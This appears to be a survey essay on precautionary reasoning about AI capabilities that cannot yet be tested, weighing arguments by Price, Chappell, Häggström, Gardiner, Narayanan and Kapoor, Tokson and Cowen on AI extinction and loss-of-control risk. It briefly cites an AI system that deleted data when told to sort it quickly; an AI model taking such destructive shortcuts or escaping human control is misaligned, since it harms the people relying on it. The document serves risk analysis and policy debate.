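# Precautionary reasoning about AI capabilities that cannot yet be tested

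## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Precautionary reasoning is reasoning about how to act when something might cause serious harm and nobody has yet established whether it will. Lawyers, philosophers and environmental regulators developed most of its vocabulary in disputes over chemicals, air pollution and the sea. AI developers and governments now face a version of this problem when they have to decide what to do with a new AI system that may have a dangerous ability, and the available tests cannot show whether it does.

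Suppose a company has just trained a new general-purpose model, and its staff suspect that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. In tests, the model does very well on written questions about virology and beats the company's previous model on some tasks that stand in for laboratory work. These results leave open the possibility that a novice could produce a weapon with the model's help, but they don't establish it, because the novice would still need equipment, controlled materials and practical skill.

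Several companies were in roughly this position in 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards on these grounds. Anthropic had named a capability threshold in advance, a level of ability at which it would require stronger protections, and defined it as significant help with such weapons for people with "basic STEM backgrounds". When Anthropic announced the safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 in *Activating ASL3 Protections*, it acknowledged that it had not determined whether the model needed them.

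A company in this position can respond in three ways. *Dismissing* means acting as if the danger isn't real and releasing the model on the same terms as the last one. *Investigating* means trying to find out whether the danger is real, through more tests, outside experts or a trial with human volunteers. *Restricting* means limiting the system before finding out, by filtering its answers, admitting only vetted users or withholding it altogether. These terms describe what a company does, so one that privately thinks there is a one in ten chance that the danger is real, but releases the model unchanged, has still dismissed it. A company can also combine these responses. Anthropic restricted Claude Opus 4 and continued testing it, keeping open the option of removing the protections if the model turned out to fall below the threshold.

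The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* starts from the usual summary of precaution, "better safe than sorry". Accepting this slogan means agreeing that an untested risk should not be dismissed, but it does not settle whether to study the risk or restrict the activity. Official documents often leave the same choice open. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, the European Commission's guidance of 2000 listed both launching a research project and passing binding law as possible precautionary measures. European food law combines research and restriction by letting authorities adopt provisional restrictions while they wait for better science.

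This matters because an unnecessary study wastes its budget and some weeks of staff time, whereas an unnecessary ban deprives everyone of whatever they would have gained from the product. An argument can easily justify the study but fall well short of justifying the ban, and much of the quarrel over untested AI capabilities comes from people using arguments that justify only a study to conclude that a ban is needed.

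### Risk and deep uncertainty

A fire insurer knows from its records roughly what share of houses of a given type burn down each year. It can multiply that share by the cost of a house to set a premium. Decision theorists reserve the word *risk* for situations like this, where people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. They call it *uncertainty* when people can list the outcomes but have no probabilities for them, or only partial and imprecise ones, and *ignorance* when the list is incomplete. Economists often call the middle case Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. In this report, *deep uncertainty* means that nobody can give the outcomes reliable probabilities.

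The model suspected of being able to help novices make a weapon belongs mostly in that middle case. The feared outcome is easy to describe, but there is no long record of comparable models and novices to show how often it happens, and the experts disagree. Some, as Bengio and colleagues report, think most novices would still fail at obtaining equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Others think a model makes the work somewhat easier than internet access alone does.

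People can still know something about a risk when they have no reliable probability for it. A study cited in the same review found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Someone who learns this should presumably worry more, even if they cannot say how much more. The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks that in most real cases, people have a vague sense of how likely the outcomes are but too little information to justify precise numbers. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025), an economist's treatment of AI regulation, adds that the mildest form of the precautionary principle does not require probabilities to be unavailable, and also applies when a regulator has a single estimate with a very wide spread. Both sides therefore tend to read too much into "we cannot quantify it", which justifies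 neither treating the probability as zero nor treating the worst case as likely.

### The precautionary principle in three strengths

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting under this kind of uncertainty. It has roots in Swedish and West German environmental law. Under a Swedish act of 1969, the authorities could impose protective measures or a ban without demonstrating that damage would occur, as long as the risk was not too remote. West German governments developed a similar idea in the 1970s in response to acid rain and the pollution of the North Sea. More than twenty definitions now exist, and Kaivanto places three of them on a scale of strictness.

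The weak version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. A government can still decline to act because a measure would cost too much or would not work. Under this principle, the company with the suspect model could not use inconclusive tests as a reason to put off a cheap filter, but Principle 15 alone would not require it to withhold the model.

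The strong version came out of a meeting of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), turned the permission into a duty to take precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The participants dropped the requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible, along with any mention of cost-effectiveness. They also placed the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that the proponent must show safety to *some* threshold, where previously an opponent had to show harm to some threshold, and critics who read it as a demand for certainty,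 as they often do, are mistaken. The participants did not specify how high the threshold should be. They did ask decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives, "including no action", so even the strong version does not automatically require prohibition.

The strictest version is such an order, which Kaivanto takes from a 2002 statement by the environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder. Blackwelder wanted decision-makers to prevent a suspect activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Taken literally, this requires a probability of 100%. That is stricter than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, which Kaivanto equates with a probability above 99% but below 100%.

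Steel's scheme divides each version of the precautionary principle into a *harm condition* (how bad the threat must be), a *knowledge condition* (how well supported it must be), and a *remedy* that someone should apply when a threat meets both conditions. The burden of proof is a fourth part.

| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 | Blackwelder, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | Serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Significant damage to health or the environment, including for future generations |
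| Knowledge condition | Full scientific certainty is lacking | Science has not fully established some causes and effects | The nature or likelihood of the damage is uncertain |
| Remedy | Cost-effective measures, without postponement | Precautionary measures, with no mention of cost | No activity |
| Burden of proof | Not assigned | On the proponent, to an unstated standard | On the proponent, who must show that no damage will occur |

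The rows can vary independently. The policy Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 required stronger protections if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. That is a Wingspread-style burden of proof, since doubt counts against the product. But the remedy was much milder than a ban, because the model still went on sale. By contrast, a developer who followed Blackwelder's rule to the letter could probably never release a general-purpose model, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

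People who say they are for or against "the" precautionary principle may therefore disagree about only one row. The drafters leave the knowledge condition vaguest. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee proposes settling it case by case, so that the strength of evidence needed to justify action depends on the pros and cons of acting and of not acting, and on who bears them. That seems sensible, but it shifts the argument to how bad each kind of error would be.

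### Two ways of being wrong

Whoever decides before the facts are in can go wrong in two directions.

| | The danger is real | The danger is illusory |
|---|---|---|
| **Treat it as illusory** | *Missed danger*: the harm arrives and nobody has prepared | Correct: people get the benefits at no extra cost |
| **Treat it as real** | Correct: the precaution prevents or reduces the harm | *False alarm*: people pay for protection against nothing |

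Statisticians call a missed danger a false negative, or type II error, and a false alarm a false positive, or type I error. With evidence of a given quality, a decision-maker can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to every model that scores above 60 on a test of weapons knowledge. If it lowers the threshold to 40, it will catch some dangerous models it would otherwise miss, but it will also put unnecessary safeguards on some harmless ones. A test that better separates dangerous models from harmless ones can reduce both errors at once, which is much of what an investigation is meant to achieve.

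Working scientists mostly guard against false alarms, because a false claim distorts later work once it is accepted, while an overlooked effect can still be found later. A regulator who wrongly believes a substance is safe may not get a second chance, so several philosophers conclude that regulators should prefer false alarms to missed dangers. This is an attractive rule of thumb, but it is incomplete, because the burden of protection can outweigh the danger. Deciding when to apply it requires calculating how much worse a missed danger must be than a false alarm.

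The harm from a false alarm also varies. Kaivanto insists that it depends on which intervention the alarm prompts. A filter that occasionally refuses a biology student's legitimate question is a nuisance, but withholding the model from everyone for a year, including medical researchers, is far worse.

The table has no row for investigating. A study postpones the final decision, but the company must still choose whether to sell the model while the study runs. During that time, the company is in the top row if it sells the model and in the bottom row if it keeps it in-house.

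### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do a given dangerous task. It is one of several kinds of safety test that developers run before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium whose classification appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), lists benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score), red-teaming (people deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour out of the system), safeguard evaluations (checks on whether the protections hold) and uplift studies. An uplift study gives some people the model and others only, say, an internet connection, and compares how well they do the same task. This kind of study comes closest to answering the question about the novice, but it is the hardest to run. Researchers who had volunteers work on an actual weapon could break national security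 law or an international treaty, and publishing the results might help an attacker. They therefore substitute harmless procedures, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and then have to judge how far the results apply to weapons work.

The field of AI capability testing is young partly because the models keep changing. Early studies of uplift, meaning how much a model increases what a person can do, found little or no effect, but they had few participants and newer models soon made them outdated. Bengio and colleagues call research on measuring AI capabilities and their real-world effects "immature and fragmented". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that studies with representative numbers of human participants are uncommon, and that companies often give uplift too little attention. Even a clear benchmark score can overstate or understate what a system does in practice,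 as *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out. Better methods will presumably be developed, but possibly later than the models they are meant to test.

### Three positions

Advocates of precaution argue that people should restrict a system before anyone has proved it dangerous if the possible harm is grave enough. Sceptics argue that a danger nobody can demonstrate does not justify burdensome limits, and that whoever wants the limits should provide the evidence. A third group wants to fund research first, then use the findings to decide whether the benefits of restriction outweigh its burdens.

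## The case for taking an unproven risk seriously

The case for precaution about AI rests on a principle that philosophers of science were already arguing over in the 1950s, that how much proof people should demand depends on what happens if they are wrong. People who want precaution therefore do not have to show that the danger is likely.

### Inductive risk

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot keep ethics out of their work, because their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared checking a sample of a drug for a lethal dose of poison with checking a sample of belt buckles for defects. Neither check can give certainty about the whole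 batch, but most people would want to be much surer about the drug than the buckles before the goods leave the factory. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*, a term that comes from Carl Hempel.

One objection is that scientists can avoid this judgment by reporting a probability and letting somebody else decide whether it is high enough. Rudner replied that anyone who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and so faces the same problem with that hypothesis. His reply may not trouble a scientist who is content to report a rough range.

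Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), draws a more practical answer from research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with it for two years and published their results in 1978. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In the last round, seven experts could not agree and decided by majority vote. Calling every borderline slide harmless will make dioxin look safer than it may be, which leads to lax regulation and possibly to more cancer, while calling every borderline slide cancerous may burden industry with unnecessary rules. The tumour count that reaches a regulator already includes these choices, so the regulator can't weigh the two errors for the pathologist.

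AI testers make the same kind of choice when a model produces a laboratory protocol with one doubtful step. They have to mark it as a pass or a fail, and the executives who decide whether to release the model may see only the total score.

This doesn't mean testers should always lean towards danger. Douglas thinks it implausible to care about only one of the two kinds of error. Hempel, whose account she builds on, insisted that a value judgement can neither support nor undermine a hypothesis. The horror of a biological weapon affects how much evidence a company should want before it acts as if a model can't help someone make one, but it isn't evidence that the model can.

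Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, turns this into a rule for AI called *evidence-proportionality*, under which a claim of safety needs stronger evidence the worse and less reversible the failure would be. Aviation regulators work to a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie uses that figure only as an analogy, because AI researchers have no accident records to calculate from, there is no settled list of ways a system can fail, and the systems keep changing. Current practice seems to fall far short of the rule. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is very small and one person classified all the papers, but even the upper statistical bound on the share of papers citing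 such a check is only 28%.

### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price applied inductive risk, a general doctrine about evidence, to public argument about AI after a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he states the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

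Price borrows two examples from Douglas. An emergency room admits many people with chest pains who turn out to be fine, because sending home one person who is having a heart attack would be much worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both cases, the side whose mistake would do more damage carries the heavier burden of proof. Price argues that when the feared outcome is the end of humanity, this burden falls on those who want to dismiss the risk, even if they are experts. They have to ask how likely they are to be wrong, and whether that likelihood is low enough for a risk of this size. He saw no sign that *Nature*'s editors had done this before they dismissed the concerns of leading computer scientists as "fearmongering".

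His main historical case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Elastic seals called O-rings had failed after a freezing night. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned their managers about them six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours for a delay. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, then overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. NASA's management told the commission of inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

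Price admits that the comparison with AI is loose. The Thiokol engineers had designed the system they were worried about, and NASA had a procedure for hearing them, even though it failed. Another difference matters more for the choice between studying and restricting. The *Challenger* engineers were asking for a launch on a warmer day, and a precaution that minor needs very little evidence to justify it.

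For AI, Price uses a safer benchmark than the shuttle, commercial aviation. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day. If they have three serious accidents a year, the rate is roughly one per 10 million flights, which he offers as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. He then concludes that the bar for taking the risk seriously is extremely low. But the level of risk people should accept differs from the level they should take seriously. A doctor will order a blood test on a faint suspicion of heart trouble, but will want to know much more before operating. Similarly, Price makes a good case for investigating the risk from AI. To justify drastic precautions, he would also need to describe their downsides.

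### A one per cent chance

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has tried to make the argument for concern as small as possible, so that a critic has to say exactly which part is wrong. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence eventually. Nothing in principle prevents it, and there is no good reason to count on politics to stop it. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years.
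2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, people could plausibly lose control of their affairs bit by bit.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. Such risks call for urgent investigation and for investment in precautions, and a 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to count as credible.

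He concludes that AI risk warrants both urgent research and precautions, and adds in a footnote that the form of the response is open to debate.

The 1% is the chance that someone builds the technology, so the chance that it kills everyone is smaller. Someone who gave superintelligence, once built, a one in ten chance of ending humanity would put the overall risk at one in a thousand. Instead of multiplying probabilities, Chappell relies on the weaker claim that nobody can be *confident* of survival, which is harder to deny but also harder to weigh against anything else.

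Chappell explains why he won't go much lower in an earlier post, *X-Risk Agnosticism*. He doesn't know the best way to estimate the chance of a global catastrophe, so he spreads his belief across several methods. Some draw on humanity's reassuring record of never having wiped itself out, and others on the alarm of many AI experts. Someone who gives even a tenth of their belief to a method that yields a 10% risk will end up with at least 1% overall, whatever the other methods yield. Chappell puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century, from all causes, at about 1%, and admits that such numbers are "basically made-up". Still, this reasoning guards against the leap that Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes, from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine".

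Chappell posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, where it drew some serious opposition. The most persistent critic, an AI researcher who posts as fergusq, argued that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the prior probability for any particular decade is well below 1%. The researcher saw little evidence to raise that figure, because current language models lacked abilities that general intelligence would need, such as noticing what they cannot do and learning it efficiently. The researcher also pointed to 1843, when Ada Lovelace translated Luigi Menabrea's enthusiastic text about Charles Babbage's planned computer and warned in her notes against exaggerated ideas of its powers. The first general-purpose digital computer came a hundred years later.

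Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade with extraordinary progress and worried experts than in one without. Lovelace and Menabrea could reasonably have allowed some chance of rapid progress while being 99% sure that they would soon hit an obstacle. Another commenter, David Mathers, offered a rough calculation. If there is a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century, spreading it evenly gives 2.5% per decade, and dividing by five to be sceptical about the next decade still leaves 0.5%. Mathers conceded that he could not prove such figures to a doubter, and fergusq replied that extraordinary claims still need extraordinary evidence. Chappell's side seems stronger on this point. He needs only a 1% chance that current methods lead to superintelligence, and to rule that out fergusq would have to be more than 99% sure about a question on which well-informed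 people disagree.

In other objections, fergusq argued that most safety research is a sidetrack because researchers cannot study a technology that does not exist. Fergusq also argued that a ban on AI research could never be lifted, since it would prevent the work that might show lifting it was safe, and that the risk is not neglected, because companies, universities and governments already spend heavily on it. Chappell said he did not know enough about safety research to judge whether it works, so the first objection went largely unanswered. It has some force against research on superintelligence, but much less against research by a company that has already trained a suspect model and can test it now. On neglect, Mathers was unsure whether charitable donors should give more money to AI safety, and thought only that society as a whole should spend something on it. If governments and companies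 are already doing so, they have accepted a good part of Chappell's conclusion.

Vasco Grilo, another commenter, put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. Even he favoured some investigation and precautions, and objected only to the word "urgent".

### The taxi and the run of releases

The mathematician Olle Häggström wants more than research. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines sitting in a taxi with two family members as a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Anyone sane would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5.

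Häggström lists three differences between the cases. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI catastrophe, the stakes are vastly larger, and the taxi driver at least asked his passengers. He thinks all three strengthen Altman's duty of restraint. He is right about consent and the size of the possible loss. But the benefits are larger too, as he acknowledges. Much of the taxi story's persuasiveness comes from the fact that the gain is only five minutes, which is trivial compared with what a very useful AI system might do for millions of people. The missing probability doesn't clearly strengthen the duty either, since the true figure could be far below 1%.

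Häggström puts the current risk of extinction from AI in double-digit percentages. He accepts that others will contest this estimate, but he thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a system, and he thinks their present tests cannot show it. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, where some physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found it very unlikely. Their report, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable", although the first test had gone ahead in July 1945. A few years later, Rudner wondered how high a probability of safety the scientists had demanded, and whether anyone had asked them the question in those terms.

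Häggström also points out that even a low risk accumulates when it is repeated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole. Suppose a company applies that limit to each release separately. If each release carries an independent probability *p* of catastrophe, the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, that chance drops below one half at the 35th release. Several companies each release several models, so 35 releases would not take long. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each one could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

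The sum depends on the risks being independent, and they may not be. If the models are all dangerous or all safe for the same reason, then getting through the first few releases is evidence about the rest, and in the extreme case the total stays at 2%. But later models are more capable, so *p* might rise. The true total could therefore be well below Häggström's figure or above it. A company won't find out which by checking each model against a fixed limit, so it needs a limit for the whole series.

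### When the worst case should decide

All these arguments require at least a rough estimate of how likely an outcome is, as well as how bad it is. Under the *maximin* rule, people ignore likelihood and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome, and it works poorly as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between an option that pays 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and one that pays 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would take the first, because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. But if the favourable circumstances had a probability of 99%, the first option would be worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9, and hardly anyone would follow the rule.

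The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), therefore reserved maximin for cases that meet four conditions, which he drew from John Rawls:

- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any such knowledge is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
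- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

AI meets the condition about likelihoods fairly easily, because Grilo's and Häggström's figures differ by a factor of more than a million, although they are not estimating quite the same thing. Human extinction and a large attack with a biological weapon are both plainly unacceptable.

Precautionary reasoning requires a threat to be realistic. Philosophers have several names for this requirement, and Jeroen Hopster notes that Henry Shue calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement". The evidence that a threat is realistic varies with the threat. A company whose model scores well on virology questions has some direct evidence, but for superintelligence people must rely on arguments like Chappell's, so the dispute with fergusq arises again.

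The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Most people will care little about what they lose if the restriction is a filter that blocks a few questions about dangerous viruses, but they will care a great deal if it is a halt to AI development. Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. Extinction is the obvious candidate. But Aaronson tolerates his 2% because other things also threaten to wipe humanity out, and AI might prevent them. If he is right, the worst outcome of not building advanced AI is also extinction, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

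The same difficulty arises in applying Read's *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* to AI. The paper argues that unreliable climate models strengthen the case for action, since things may turn out worse than predicted as well as better. Read says this holds when the upside is relatively small and the downside has no clear limit. Greenhouse gas emissions may fit that description, but AI has no clear limit on its upside or its downside.

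Some philosophers doubt that precaution can be reduced to a single rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) responds to Gardiner with a few practices from navigation that together match people's intuitions about caution better than his principle does. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a way to give worst cases extra weight without letting them alone determine the decision. This approach looks more promising for AI, where the possible benefits are too large to ignore.

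### How far each argument reaches

| Argument | Investigating | Restricting |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive risk (Rudner, Douglas) | Yes, when a missed danger would be grave | Only if a missed danger would be worse than the restriction by a wide enough margin |
| Big bang, low bar (Price) | Yes, even at a very low probability | Cheap measures, such as a short delay; costly ones need a separate argument |
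| The 1% argument (Chappell) | Yes, urgently | Some precautions, of a kind he leaves open |
| Burden on developers (Häggström) | Yes, and the developers must do it | Yes, until they show that the risk is small |
| Qualified maximin (Gardiner) | Hardly at all | Yes, where all four conditions hold |

Maximin gives little support to research because it is meant for cases where the decision-maker cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. A study of a restricted model is useful mainly because it might show that the restriction is unnecessary and so restore the benefits people were missing. Someone who hardly cares about those benefits has little reason to fund the study.

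Häggström's argument goes furthest, but it depends on a level of acceptable risk that he declines to specify, beyond saying that it lies far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present level. Without a figure, a developer would not know when it had met his standard, and his rule could in practice mean anything from a demand for better tests to a permanent ban.

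## The case against acting on risks that cannot be demonstrated

Many sceptics think that even a precise limit from Häggström would help little, because nobody could tell whether a developer had complied with it. They also doubt that ignorance about AI is a reason to fear it, and they point out that precautions can themselves do harm. Most of their arguments count against restricting AI, but fewer count against studying it.

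### Numbers without a method

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) identify three possible ways a forecaster could justify a probability of human extinction from AI to somebody who doubts it. They think all three fail so badly that governments should not base policy on the resulting estimates.

One way to estimate a risk is to count comparable past cases, called a *reference class*, as a fire insurer does. For extinction through AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these can be used to predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

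Another method is to work out the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests also help them calculate how big an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would keep control of such an AI.

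That leaves expert judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods that work well for political events, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The top quarter of AI experts gave 12% or more, while the bottom quarter of superforecasters gave figures that look like zero on the published graph. The participants' written reasons were mostly ordinary speculation, for example that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

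Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that track records could not show whom to trust. Forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G badly overestimates one-in-a-million disasters. Their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and then by at most one percentage point. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, their average gap is of order ε² on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Individual scores vary by chance much more than that. The random error in an average over *N* forecasts is about √(0.1/*N*), so detecting the gap takes on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, forecasts. With the Brier score, another common measure, the gap is of order ε³ and detecting it takes about a trillion.

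Skeptics suspect that published risk estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score, which is used to grade forecasts, also pushes estimates up because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. A forecaster with only a vague range in mind therefore has reason to report the upper end.

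This part of the case is weaker. If no track record can show that G exaggerates rare disasters, none can show that real forecasters do, and the selection effects are a reason to suspect exaggeration but not a measure of it. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for thinking the figures too low less persuasive, and mostly set them aside because only high estimates are being used to argue for limiting people's freedom. They hold that whoever wants the limits has to justify the numbers, since a liberal state should not restrict people because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their disagreement with Price is therefore partly political, since he puts the burden of proof on whoever might cause the greater harm, while they put it on whoever wants to use the power of the state.

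They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They also see a use for forecasts of nearer events, such as when AI will reach a given benchmark score or change how people do a job, because forecasters can build a track record on those. For the company with the suspect model, this is an argument for running the uplift study, but it is little help in deciding what to do if the results are unclear.

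The law professor Matthew Tokson answered them within weeks in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He points out that regulators have long acted on risks they could only estimate or guess at, including climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. He admits that AI is more uncertain than any of these, but he thinks a rule against acting on beliefs that reasonable people reject would wipe out a large part of existing law. Tokson accepts that policymakers might still decide against a regulation because its likely costs exceed its likely benefits, but claims only that uncertainty is not a sufficient reason to reject it.

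Tokson also thinks that people can estimate the probability after all, by multiplying the chance that somebody builds AI more capable than humans, the chance that its goals conflict with human interests, and the chance that it then wipes humanity out. Each part has precedents. Computers already beat people at chess and Go, existing AI systems have found destructive shortcuts (one, told to sort data quickly, deleted it), and humans have raised the extinction rate of other species by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

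Multiplying the three probabilities may not give a useful number. If somebody can place each one only between 5% and 50%, the product could lie anywhere from 0.0125% to 12.5%, which is roughly the spread that Narayanan and Kapoor complained about in the tournament. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave a risk of 10% or more, but the tournament's AI experts had a median of 3%, so the estimate depends on which experts one asks. His point about regulatory history is much stronger. It is enough to defend the bill he had in mind, California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. But the maximin strategy he recommends needs further support, because it depends on Gardiner's conditions, including the awkward one about caring little for gains.

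Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, concede even more to the sceptics and still think people can make progress. In their view, analysts of advanced AI cannot yet list the things that might go wrong, let alone give them probabilities. They propose that one group write detailed stories of catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently, put a likelihood and a cost on each. Officials would combine the results, and the two groups would then start again. The simplest version of their mathematics treats the total loss by time *t* as the sum

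X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. Even this needs some idea of how large a single loss might be, and a good scenario is meant to supply it.

American terrorism insurance offers a precedent. The federal programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium went off at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with a given wind. The insurers did not have to estimate how likely the attack was. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate the likelihood too, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can do. Carpenter and colleagues' method seems more promising for estimating the cost of a disaster than its likelihood, though it may also show that some frightening stories are implausible when somebody has to write down every step.

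### Radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen agrees that nobody can predict where AI will lead, and concludes that people should go ahead with it. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen (2023) notes that nobody at the beginning of printing foresaw its effects, which included the scientific revolution and, much later, the spread of Lenin's and Hitler's writings. He argues that anyone replaying history would still accept the printing press. He calls his attitude to AI "radical agnosticism" and considers every specific long-term scenario unlikely, including extinction. He also suspects that long debate about the far future makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated society holds together.

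Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, described the safe uncertainty fallacy in reply to a post by Cowen. He also looked for a better argument in the post and considered three candidates.

Cowen may mean that things which kill off humanity are very rare, so the risk must be low until someone proves otherwise. Alexander replies that this depends on the comparison. No major invention since agriculture has wiped people out, which suggests a risk near zero, but a more intelligent human-like species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. Cowen may instead mean that extinction is one possibility among a hundred and so has a probability of about 1%. In response, Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens may be scientists, missionaries or long dead, but thinking of another ninety harmless explanations would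 not make anyone feel safer. The last possible reading is that people should treat anything unproven as having no chance of being true. Alexander compares this to the early weeks of Covid-19, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

These replies are good, but Alexander's rule for total ignorance has the same flaw he finds in counting scenarios. He says someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But someone who knows nothing about the colour of a ball can't give 50% each to red, blue and green. Ignorance yields neither a low nor a high probability of disaster.

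Alexander also leaves out the passage that best supports Cowen's conclusion. Cowen asks whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land, and answers that everyone is about to leave the ground anyway. Americans have lived for decades with little radical technological change and with their country dominant, and he expects that calm to end whatever they do about AI. If they refused AI, they would face the upheaval without the benefits, which might include help against other threats to human survival. Refusing might also let China take the lead, and Cowen sees no realistic prospect of an international agreement. So he has a reason for going ahead besides ignorance, and he supports alignment research and has funded some of it.

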